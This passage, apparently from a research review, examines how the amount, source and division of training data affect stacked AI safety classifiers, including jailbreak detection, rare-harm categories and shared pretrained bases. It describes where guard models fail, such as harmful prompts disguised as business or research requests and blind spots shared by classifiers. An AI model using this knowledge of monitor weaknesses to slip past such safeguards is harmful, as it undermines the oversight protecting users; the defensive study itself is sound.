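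To measure the effect of quantity, they fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on subsets of this data and measured the share of jailbreaks it caught with false alarms held to fixed limits. Classifiers trained on more data caught substantially more. Larger models also caught more when the researchers trained five sizes on the same amount of data. In a third experiment, they used a quarter of the training text and varied how many kinds of alteration they applied to the examples. Using more kinds generally helped, so variety has some value apart from quantity.

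Adding synthetic harmless conversations on permitted topics also improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, even though the training set already contained ordinary harmless conversations. If a classifier gives high scores to both school chemistry and weapons chemistry, the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking students, which lets more attacks through. Splitting a pool in half also halves the harmless examples available to each classifier, which can raise the miss rate in the same way.

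### Guard models that stop improving

Other experiments found that extra data soon stopped helping. Most of them report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, or one minus the miss rate. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its average F1 across several safety benchmarks was 0.828 after training on 500 randomly chosen WildGuard examples, 0.842 after 5,000 and 0.841 after the full training set. With Aegis 2.0, another public safety dataset, the average was 0.841 after 5,000 examples and 0.846 after all of them. Repeated runs typically varied by less than 0.005, so most of these differences are close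 to noise.

This curve flattened at far fewer examples than half of WildGuard's roughly 87,000. But each training example came with an explanation written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which may have taught the classifier more than a label alone would. The same base model scored 0.832 when trained on the full set without explanations, barely more than when trained on 500 examples with them. So 5,000 examples may not be enough for a developer who has only labels.

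The curve was still rising in an experiment with much less data, where the full training pool had only about 2,000 examples. *ForeSight* (2026) compares five detectors that try to predict from the start of a model's answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. Four use the model's internal signals, and the fifth, an older language model called RoBERTa, uses the text. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

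| Detector | Quarter of the data | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | 63.4 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Latent Guard | 62.8 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| TPC | 31.3 | 31.3 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| MULI | 43.7 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 45.9 |

Halving the training data lowered the scores of the two best detectors by about 3.5 points each and TPC's by almost 15. ForeSight gained 5.2 points from the first doubling and 3.6 from the second, much as a power law would predict, but Latent Guard gained more from the second doubling than from the first. RoBERTa scored the same at every data size, which suggests that its outputs didn't change, so its flat curve isn't evidence that it had learned all it could.

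Accuracy can also stay flat with less data because the classifier has little to learn. *StepShield* (2026) tests a monitor for AI agents that uses hand-written rules and needs training data only to set its thresholds. The monitor caught 21% of harmful behavior with a false-alarm rate of 19.9% when given 320 training pairs, and 20% with a false-alarm rate of 19.7% when given 639. Halving the data made almost no difference, but with either amount the monitor did about as well as flagging a fifth of cases at random.

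Comparisons between released guard models can't replace these experiments, because the models differ in more than their training data. *TRACE* (2026) notes that YuFeng-XGuard-8B beats Qwen3Guard-8B, which comes from the same family of base models but trained on less data. It calls this only suggestive, because the labels and training methods also differed. Model size seems to matter modestly. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, average F1 on English prompts rises from 88.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 90.0% for one with 8 billion, using whichever of each model's two strictness settings did better on each benchmark.

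### Why attacks may need more data

Sharma and colleagues' classifiers kept improving with more data, while Sreedhar and colleagues' stopped improving at 5,000 examples. The two teams used different models and training methods, but the difference may also come from their tests. Sharma and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, many of which used changes that were not in the training data. Sreedhar and colleagues averaged results over public benchmarks that include many plain requests.

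Theory gives one reason why resisting attacks might take more data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a task in which each input has many large features and one tiny one. The tiny feature alone reveals the right label, so a simple classifier can learn to label unaltered inputs perfectly. The large features also determine the label, but through a rule so complicated that learning it takes an enormous number of examples. An attacker who can make small changes can erase the tiny feature, leaving the classifier to rely on the large ones. They proved that for any dataset size, there is a task of this kind on which every learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack, barely better than guessing.

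More training data also reliably improved resistance to small changes on three standard image datasets. Rewording a prompt differs from altering pixels, but a word that usually marks a harmful request could serve the same role as the tiny feature. A classifier might do well on a benchmark by spotting such words, then miss a request that avoids them. If so, a benchmark curve that has flattened at 5,000 examples would underestimate how much halving the data weakens the classifier against an attacker.

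Where the curve really is flat, dividing the data loses little accuracy but may also achieve little. If 40,000 examples produce almost the same classifier as 80,000, then which examples are in the sample probably has little effect on what the classifier misses. The shared-sample term described earlier is then small, so a random split can't reduce it by much. As the pool grows, both the accuracy lost to a random split and the benefit from it tend to shrink.

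### What F1 hides from a developer

Evaluating a stack of classifiers requires the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, but researchers rarely plot that against the amount of training data. F1 can rise while false alarms get much worse. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Shieldstral*. They built a 3-billion-parameter classifier that answers questions about content, such as whether it promotes violence, and tested it on categories of harm that they had defined separately from its training categories.

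| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public datasets plus generated examples | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |

The generated examples cut the miss rate from 54% to 5%. But the false-alarm rate, which can be worked out because about 62% of the test items matched the category in the question, rose from under 10% to about 50%. Both versions used a threshold of 0.5, so some of the gain in F1 came from answering "yes" more often. A developer with a 1% false-alarm limit can't tell from these figures which version would miss fewer items.

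The mix of training examples can change how readily a classifier flags content, even when the amount of data is the same. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made its model more permissive with borderline content. If a developer divides safe and harmful examples unevenly between two layers, one layer may therefore flag less and miss more, and the developer may mistake this for a difference in skill.

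*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) fine-tuned a guard model on reworded versions of 450 harmful requests and a matching set of harmless ones, then set its threshold on ordinary prompts. When every harmless request was built around an alarming word, the model gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts a score close to 1, so the threshold had to rise to 0.9995 and recall fell to 0.40. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data fixed the problem. After that, using 1,500 harmless requests with alarming words instead of 450 made no difference.

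A classifier can also do poorly when its harmless training prompts come from the wrong source. In an earlier version of the same experiment, these prompts came from OpenAssistant, but the researchers set the threshold on prompts from WildChat, another public collection of conversations. Every fine-tuned model needed a threshold above 0.99, and one did worse than the guard model had before fine-tuning.

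A measured false-alarm rate applies only to the traffic it was measured on. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a benchmark of much harder science questions. Two layers tuned to the same false-alarm limit on general traffic could have very different false-alarm rates at a company whose users are chemists.

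### Training on one source and testing on another

Most of the experiments above that vary the amount of data draw every subset from one pool. Training each layer on a separate source lowers accuracy further, because each layer has to judge content unlike its own training data. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) measured this loss in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. They trained a guard model, LR-Guard, separately on three datasets, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each time. The table gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over three training runs. WildGuardMix is WildGuard's dataset, and ToxicChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot.

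| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each dataset's test, the model trained on that dataset did best, by 6 to 15 points. Among older guard models, WildGuard shows a similar gap, scoring 88.9% on its own test and 81.9% on Aegis 2.0, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 scores about 77% on both. The datasets also differ in size, but size probably explains little of these gaps. Sreedhar and colleagues used the same base model and two of the same datasets, and found that training on the full set instead of 5,000 examples changed average F1 by at most half a point.

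Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are promising candidates for separate sourcing. The models trained on them average F1 scores of 85.5% and 85.6% on those two tests, but each is stronger on its own kind of content. Such pairs are favorable under Littlewood and Miller's theory because neither model is much weaker overall. The ToxicChat model averages 76.6% on the same tests, so it would be a weaker choice for pairing. F1 doesn't show whether the extra errors are misses or false alarms, or whether two models make them on the same items.

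Some of the drop between datasets reflects differences in their labeling rules. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which a developer can treat as either unsafe or safe. Counting it as unsafe gives the 8-billion-parameter version an F1 of 91.4% on the first Aegis dataset and 68.9% on ToxicChat. Counting it as safe gives the same model 76.0% and 82.8%.

Classifiers can also learn to recognize which dataset a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets, several of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A probe can do well on such data by, for example, labeling text that looks like an office email as harmless because the emails in its training data came from a harmless dataset. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probe ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6%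 of the time. This fell to 91.2% when Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, and several standard remedies failed to close the gap.

Two layers trained on different datasets might therefore learn different shortcuts. Their errors would be more diverse, but neither layer would be reliable on a new kind of attack. Testing on held-out examples from the same datasets would not reveal this weakness.

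The losses on new prompts can be much larger. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guard models had seen the public prompts in training. But the new prompts also used disguises that were harder to detect, such as business or research requests, and 135 of them were harmful, so the drop reflects the prompts' difficulty as well as their unfamiliarity.

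Classifiers also lose much of their accuracy when the test covers harms missing from their training data. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tested Hate-BERT, a classifier trained on hate speech, on web pages that also included sexual content, misinformation, self-harm and crime. It missed 71% of the harmful pages, and 22% after fine-tuning on pages from the new source.

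### What separate sourcing has to make up for

To estimate roughly how these losses affect a stack, suppose half of the harmful traffic resembles source A and half resembles source B. A layer trained on both sources misses 10% of each kind, while a layer trained on only one misses 10% of that kind and 16% of the other.

Two layers that both train on both sources jointly miss 5.5% of harmful traffic if their misses have a correlation of 0.5 within each kind. A pair with one layer per source does better only if its correlation within each kind is below about 0.35. If each layer misses 25% of the kind it did not train on, the correlation must be below about 0.23. These figures ignore the further accuracy each layer would lose by training on fewer examples.

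Training two classifiers on data from separate sources could plausibly lower the correlation between their errors more than randomly splitting one dataset does. But none of the studies above trained matched pairs both ways and counted the harmful items that both classifiers missed, so it is not known whether the reduction is large enough to offset the lost accuracy.

### When less data does better

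More examples help only if their labels are good enough. Adding automatically generated attacks to the training data improved Sharma and colleagues' first system. They left such data out of the later system because many of the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics, which made the labels noisier. They also warn that training on low-quality attacks may make a classifier worse, though they did not test all of their advice in controlled experiments.

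Adding good examples from a different source can also lower accuracy on the original task. When Calvi and colleagues added 4.4 million generated examples to 45.2 million public ones, F1 on Aegis 2.0 fell from 88.5% to 87.1%. Blending the weights of a model trained with the generated examples, a model trained without them, and a little of a general-purpose model recovered most of the loss. The blended model also scored 88.7% on the new categories, higher than either of the first two models.

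To improve its labels, the Qwen team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labeled the half it had not trained on, and the team marked an example as controversial when the two models disagreed. Using separate halves matters because a model tends to repeat the labels it trained on, including the wrong ones. The team later split the data again to correct other labeling errors, with a larger model as a teacher. The final classifier can still train on all the corrected examples, so it loses no data to these splits.

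Calvi and colleagues cleaned public data by removing examples that a language model labeled differently. This can remove mistakes, but also veiled requests that the original labelers labeled correctly and the language model did not. *ForeSight* filters more strictly, keeping only answers that three language models labeled the same way. For one of the monitored models, this excluded about a quarter of the answers from both training and testing, so the scores in the table above measure performance on the clearer cases.

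A classifier can inherit mistakes from the model that labeled its training data. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label web pages, then trained their own classifier on the labeled pages. Most of the classifier's false alarms were news reports that described harm without promoting it, and GPT-4o also mislabeled pages of this kind. Even layers trained on separately sourced data could share such a fault if the developer used the same language model to label or clean both datasets.

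## Rare catastrophic harms, where examples are too few to divide

Developers often have the fewest examples of the harms they most want to stop. Randomly splitting the training data in half leaves each classifier with only half of those examples, so a split that reduces overall accuracy only slightly can reduce accuracy considerably in these categories.

### How few examples there are

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces GuardZoo, a set of 32,460 labeled conversations drawn from nine earlier safety datasets. It sorts harmful content into 15 categories. The table counts the conversations that fall into a single category and also shows who can label each kind of harm.

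| Harm | Examples in GuardZoo | Who can label it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, discrimination and harassment | 2,259 | Trained general annotators |
| Self-harm | 394 | Trained general annotators |
| Terrorism and organized crime | 154 | Trained general annotators |
| Child abuse | 70 | General annotators for text; for images, only organizations with legal access |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No separate count | For nuclear weapons, government specialists with classified knowledge |

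The count of 70 child abuse examples is a minimum, because about 35% of GuardZoo's harmful conversations fall into several categories, and some of those involve children. Examples about weapons of mass destruction are presumably among the 1,758 in the category "physical harm, weapons and drugs", but the totals don't show how many there are.

Other collections have similar gaps. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found far more prompts on fraud and hacking than on self-harm. Removing duplicates and poor items left many categories with too few prompts for a balanced benchmark, even at ten per category, so the team wrote new ones. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) report that WildGuard's data cover child sexual abuse and suicide poorly. They also wanted more examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors for their own dataset.

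A category that is scarce in datasets is not always scarce in conversations. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a labeled random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 0.24% was sexual content involving minors and 0.17% was hateful content. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) took 68 harmful prompts from a public collection of real chats, with a cap on each category. Seventeen concerned child sexual exploitation and 14 concerned hate, but none concerned indiscriminate weapons. A developer with real traffic can therefore hope to find more text about child abuse, but will probably find few requests for help with a weapon of mass destruction.

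### Who can hold and label them

GuardZoo's labels come from a core team of 20 to 30 annotators who passed a qualifying exam. Ghosh and colleagues used about twelve at a time, eight with backgrounds in creative writing and four in engineering. At least three of them labeled each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. Annotators like these can judge whether a message is insulting, but few could tell whether a question about reactors comes from a curious student or from someone trying to build a bomb.

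For its nuclear classifier, Anthropic depended on the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff spent a year testing the company's models. The agency then wrote a list of warning signs, classified at a level that let it share them. Anthropic built the classifier from this list and wrote test prompts, and the NNSA checked that the results matched the right labels. Anthropic could not have checked the results alone, and a second team of labelers with the same knowledge would be hard to find outside government.

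For child sexual abuse images, the obstacle is legal, since possessing them is a crime in most countries. OpenAI worked through the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to train and test an image classifier, released in November 2026, on access-controlled data from past cases. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If a platform used two classifiers with these detection rates, and their misses were independent within each group, about 15% of the images tagged as showing Black people would still get past both, compared with at most 2.4% of the rest.

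A classifier trained on a different archive might miss different images. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the UK's Child Abuse Image Database as one such source and expect classifiers trained on it to perform differently. It is the best prospect for separate sourcing in this category. But developers of other classifiers publish no comparable figures, so a platform can't tell whether a second classifier would catch the images that OpenAI's misses.

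### What halving does to a small category

On the illustrative learning curve from the previous section, a classifier trained on 200 examples of a harm misses 26.5% of cases, and one trained on 100 misses 32.9%. The next table applies this curve to some of GuardZoo's counts. The break-even correlation again assumes that two layers trained on all the examples have an error correlation of 0.5.

| Harmful examples | Miss rate with all of them | Miss rate with half | Break-even correlation |
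|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (child abuse) | 36.9% | 46.2% | 0.16 |
| 154 (terrorism) | 28.7% | 35.8% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 26.5% | 32.9% | 0.27 |
| 2,259 (hate speech) | 13.1% | 15.8% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 10.6% | 0.40 |

With 10,000 examples, dividing them is worthwhile if the correlation falls from 0.5 to just under 0.40. With 200 examples it has to fall to 0.27, and with 70 it has to fall almost to zero.

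A random split also tends to help more when samples are small, so dividing the data might lower the correlation more for a rare harm than for a common one. But the reduction may not be large enough, and a developer would struggle to find out whether it is.

### Why a gain would be hard to confirm

If a stack's true joint miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no joint misses among n independent test items is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, so after seeing no joint misses in n items, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". No joint misses in 300 items therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000 items with no joint misses.

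Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a real example of about this size. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test set had more than 300 synthetic prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which would leave roughly 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. Zero false alarms on 80 prompts is compatible with an underlying rate of almost 4%. By comparison, Sharma and colleagues reported that their chemical-weapons classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

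The rule also assumes that test items are independent, and synthetic ones often are not. Anthropic generated its test cases from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, then refined the classifier over several rounds of feedback. If 300 prompts were all variations on 30 originals, passing them would be closer to passing 30 independent tests, for which the rule of three gives a limit of 10%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that synthetic prompts were used for both training and testing, which would make the test even easier.

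Real test items must come from the same small supply. Suppose a developer with 200 examples sets aside 100 for testing. Layers trained on all 100 remaining examples each miss 32.9%, and layers trained on separate halves of them each miss 41.1%. The smaller training set lowers the break-even correlation from 0.27 to 0.20. Two layers that share data and have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about 22% of harmful items, but a test with 100 items can measure that rate only to within about eight points either way. Any plausible benefit from dividing the data would be smaller than this margin of error. Rotating which examples are held out allows all 200 to be used for testing, but the margin is still about five points.

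### Examples written from a policy

When examples are scarce, a language model can write more. Sharma and colleagues had one generate examples from their list of permitted and forbidden topics, and they note that a developer can cover a new threat by editing the list. The resulting labels can also train other kinds of safeguard, such as probes.

Synthetic data change the tradeoff because the developer no longer has to divide a fixed pool. The developer can generate a separate full-sized set for each layer, which meets the condition in Salako and Strigini's theorem without reducing the data for either layer.

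The two layers still share the generator, though. If it never writes a certain kind of veiled request, none of the sets it produces will contain one. In Sharma and colleagues' first system, even the automatically generated attacks started from the same synthetic questions as the other examples, so a gap in those questions could carry through to everything built on them. Using a different generator and a different policy for each layer might help, provided that different people write the policies. This may not be possible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered its approach to other AI companies so that they could build similar classifiers with the NNSA, and if a company stacked two of these, they might both rely on that one agency's warning signs.

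Synthetic prompts can also be too clear-cut. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, Anthropic's classifier flagged some harmless conversations about them. A later step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The company concluded that real conversations often fall into gray areas that synthetic data rarely capture.

Markov and colleagues compared classifiers trained on about 90,000 public examples, on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and on all of these plus 60,000 labeled examples from real traffic. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for each classifier on real traffic. A perfect classifier would score 1.

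| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With real traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Real traffic improved the classifier on every category, while synthetic data improved it on two, made little difference on self-harm and made it worse on graphic violence. The synthetic examples seem to have been mostly templates for correcting bias in judgments of hateful content, so this is not a fair test of synthetic data for self-harm. In a separate experiment, adding unchecked synthetic examples, twice as many as the labeled ones, made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that such data help mainly when good labels are scarce. If they are right, synthetic data should help most with rare harms.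 These were small models by current standards, and today's generators write far better text.

The law limits the use of generated training data for detecting child sexual abuse images. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence covering AI models optimized to create such images. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that German law can expose developers and researchers, as well as users, to legal risk. Even testing a model for this material is legally sensitive. While the UK bill was before Parliament, the responsible minister proposed a defence for such testing in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). Permission to test a model does not by itself permit generating a training set. In the United States, OpenAI asks states for a safe harbor for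 good-faith prevention work in its *Child Protection Blueprint*.

### Searching real traffic

Active search means using the current classifier to choose which real conversations people should label. Markov and colleagues scored 500,000 items from OpenAI's traffic in each of three rounds and selected about 2,000 for labeling. They chose some at random, some for their high classifier scores, and some for scores close to 0.5. The share of sexual content involving minors rose from 0.24% in a random sample to 2.42%, and that of hateful threats from 0.03% to 0.67%. In a batch of 2,000, that is about 48 examples of sexual content involving minors instead of 5, and about 13 hateful threats instead of fewer than one.

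A developer could double a pool of 70 examples this way in two rounds. But search can only find examples that are already in the data. If one conversation in a million is a real attempt to build a nuclear weapon, a sample of 500,000 conversations will more likely than not contain none.

The search also rarely selects harmful requests that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, except in the random part of the sample. If both layers train on the results of one search, both inherit that blind spot. Another known method is to label items on which several models disagree, which Markov and colleagues mention but did not use. A developer with two layers could do this easily, and it would find requests that one layer misses, but not those that both miss.

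### Sharing the rare examples and dividing the rest

A developer can divide the training data for some categories of harm and share it for others. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 examples of a common harm and 200 of a rare one, and that dividing either set would lower the correlation between the two layers on that harm from 0.5 to 0.3. On the illustrative curve, dividing the common examples lowers the joint miss rate for that harm from 4.9% to 4.0%, but dividing the rare ones raises the rate for the rare harm from 16.7% to 17.5%. The developer would therefore do best to divide the common examples and give both layers all 200 rare ones.

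Both layers learn any mistake in those 200 examples, so sharing them loses the protection against bad records that disjoint partitions provide. However, an expert can check 200 examples one by one, which would be impractical for 100,000.

No published experiment seems to have tested this arrangement on a stack. The closest is RouteGuard, from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, which divides the work by category of harm. A router sends each conversation to one or more of five small expert classifiers. One handles child abuse along with self-harm, weapons and other physical harms, so all the child-abuse examples stay together. With experts of 0.6 billion parameters, the average F1 across the categories in this group was 78.6%, compared with 73.1% for a single classifier of the same size trained on everything. At 8 billion parameters, the advantage shrank to about two points.

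These scores cover only harmful conversations, so they don't measure false alarms on harmless ones. RouteGuard also has only one expert for each harm, so it has no backup trained to flag child abuse if the router sends a conversation to the wrong expert or the right expert misses it. A stack that uses the any-flag rule needs at least two layers that can each recognize the rare harm.

### Borrowing from related categories

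A classifier may detect a category of harm better than its number of training examples suggests. A model that has learned to spot requests for illegal drug synthesis has probably learned something that helps it spot requests about chemical weapons. Ghosh and colleagues tested a guard model on four kinds of content missing from its training categories, giving it a written definition of each. Its F1 was 0.72 on financial advice, 0.88 on legal advice, 0.90 on medical advice and 0.70 on requests for explicit images. Adding conversations that taught the model to keep to an assigned topic raised all four scores, with explicit images rising to 0.77.

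This is encouraging, but the test prompts were synthetic, and three of the four categories resemble "unauthorized advice", which the training data included. Transfer can also fail badly, as it did for the hate-speech classifier that Mendu and colleagues tested.

Where transfer works, it weakens both the case for dividing rare examples and the case against it. Suppose a classifier has 200 examples of a rare harm, and data from related categories helps it as much as another 800 would. If both layers keep all the related data and divide only the 200, each has the equivalent of 900 examples instead of 1,000. Its miss rate rises only from 16.4% to 16.9%, and the break-even correlation is 0.48. But both layers would have learned to detect the rare harm mostly from the same related examples, so the correlation might hardly fall.

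## Experiments on models that share a pretrained base

Two safety classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model both inherit what it learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning usually adjusts this without replacing it. If the base model represents some kind of veiled request much as it represents ordinary conversation, both classifiers start with that weakness, and training them on separate labeled examples may not correct it in either.

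Different makers often start from the same base. The Roblox guard model and LR-Guard come from separate teams, but both teams fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, requires technical, managerial and financial independence between the organization that builds a system and the one that verifies it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that two teams like these could meet all three conditions and still share the blind spots of their common base, but it does not measure this.

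Salako and Strigini's model of shared influences can include the base. For two layers that share both a base and a training sample,

joint miss rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) + shared-base term + shared-sample term

The shared-base term measures how much a layer's chance of missing an item varies from one base to another, averaged over items. The shared-sample term is defined as before, but with the base held fixed. Dividing the fine-tuning data removes only the shared-sample term.

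This can cancel the benefit of dividing the data. In the earlier example with moderate variation in difficulty, dividing the data removed a shared-sample term of 2.24 points and lowered the joint miss rate from 4.32% to 3.25%. If half of that term came from a shared base and remained after the division, the half-data layers would jointly miss 4.37%, slightly more than the 4.32% without dividing.

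### Agreement on unfamiliar data

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned many copies of individual base models and measured how often the copies gave the same answers. They wanted to estimate a model's accuracy on a new kind of data without labeling any of it.

Their method relies on a pattern called agreement-on-the-line. Take a collection of models and measure each one's accuracy on familiar data, which comes from the same source as its training data, and on unfamiliar data from elsewhere. On many tasks the results lie close to a straight line:

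Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative distribution, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. Agreement is the share of items on which two models give the same answer. For networks trained from scratch, agreement on the two kinds of data tends to follow the same line as accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can use it to estimate a and b and then predict accuracy on the unfamiliar data.

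The pattern appears only if the models' errors differ enough. Accuracy usually falls on unfamiliar data, so agreement has to fall with it. For two yes-or-no classifiers with the same error rate, agreement also determines how often both are wrong:

joint error rate = error rate − half the disagreement rate

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of familiar items and 70% of unfamiliar ones, and agree on 90% of the familiar items. If they follow the line, they agree on 70% of the unfamiliar items and are both wrong on 15%. If they still agree on 86% of the unfamiliar items, they are both wrong on 23%. A developer who trusted the line would then predict 86% accuracy on the unfamiliar items, when the true figure is 70%.

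Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the base, varying one part of the process at a time. Some copies differed only in the random starting weights of the head, the final layer that turns the base's internal signals into an answer. Others differed only in the order of the training examples. A third group trained on different random samples, each usually 10% of the training data. The table shows the gap between predicted and true scores as a percentage of the true score. In linear probing, the researchers trained only the head.

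| Base model and fine-tuning | Unfamiliar data | Random heads | Different order | Different samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear probing | Corrupted photographs | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium, all weights | Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, all weights | Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| OPT-125M, all weights | Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.5% | 11.4% | 11.2% |
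| BERT, all weights | Questions about Amazon reviews | 14.7% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| OPT-125M, all weights | Whether one sentence follows from another | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium, linear probing | Whether one sentence follows from another | 5.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

CLIP learned from images and their captions, and the other three are language models, small by current standards. In every row but the last, random heads gave the best predictions. Copies that trained on different samples tended to agree almost as often on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, even though they were less accurate on it, so they agreed more than their accuracy warranted. An unanticipated attack is also unfamiliar data, so two layers of the stack fine-tuned on separate data might agree too much when differences between them matter most.

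The samples were drawn independently, so they could overlap. This probably made little difference, because two random 10% samples share only about a tenth of their examples. The small size of the samples could have mattered more, so Saxena and colleagues also compared all three groups using equal amounts of training data. They still concluded that only random heads reliably produced the pattern.

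The effect weakened as training moved the models further from their base. When the researchers fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights, the prediction error was 33.6% with different samples and 29.4% with random heads, a much smaller gap than with linear probing. For an image network trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through its data, any of the three kinds of variation was enough.

In another exception, all three kinds of variation worked when GPT-2 wrote out its answers instead of marking them in a passage. Saxena and colleagues think the enormous number of possible answers already made the models differ enough. Many guard models also write out their verdicts, but they usually choose among a few fixed labels, so this explanation may not apply to them.

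These experiments tested whether agreement fell in step with accuracy, not which group agreed least. Copies trained on different samples could disagree often on both kinds of data and still break the pattern. Earlier work on networks trained from scratch, which Saxena and colleagues discuss, found that different training samples produced the most disagreement on familiar data. The experiments suggest that separate fine-tuning data may do little against new attacks, but they didn't count joint misses, so they don't show how correlated the errors of two filters would be.

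### Separate training data at equal size

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, counted joint failures directly. They were concerned about cases such as a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects, and they tested whether shared training data makes such cases more common. Their measure is

homogenization = share of people whom every model fails ÷ product of the models' error rates

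The ratio of two models' joint error rate to the product of their individual error rates equals 1 if their errors are independent. If both models have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the ratio is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. For example, two models that each miss 10% of harmful items, with an error correlation of 0.5, would have a ratio of 5.5.

Bommasani and colleagues first trained models without a pretrained base, using tabular data about people: 1,000 German credit contracts, 21,790 American law students, and US census survey records for 3.6 million people. For each dataset, they trained two or three models to predict different things about the same people. One law-school model, for example, predicted whether a student would pass the bar exam, and another whether the student's grades would be above average.

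The researchers compared two arrangements. In the fixed arrangement, all k models trained on the same n examples. In the disjoint arrangement, each model trained on its own n examples, for kn in total. They tested logistic regression, support vector machines, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, and ran each comparison 25 times with different samples and training runs.

The two arrangements had nearly identical error rates, but the disjoint one usually produced fewer shared failures. The gap in shared failures was largest for small training sets. Bommasani and colleagues report that it tended to close as the sets grew, which fits the earlier argument that the shared-sample term shrinks with more data. On the credit and law-school data, however, some of the gap remained after the error rates had settled at the same level.

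In parts of the census experiment with logistic regression, however, the disjoint arrangement had at least as many shared failures as the fixed one. Few people were failed by every model, so random variation strongly affects these counts. Salako and Strigini's guarantee that separate influences never raise the expected joint failure rate doesn't rule out real exceptions here, because it applies to versions built the same way for the same job, and these models performed different tasks.

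These experiments are also an imperfect guide to safety stacks because the models were trained on different tasks. Two safety classifiers trained on the same labeled prompts can both learn the same labeling mistake, which can't happen when two models share training inputs but have different labels. Dividing the classifiers' data might therefore remove more shared failures than it did here.

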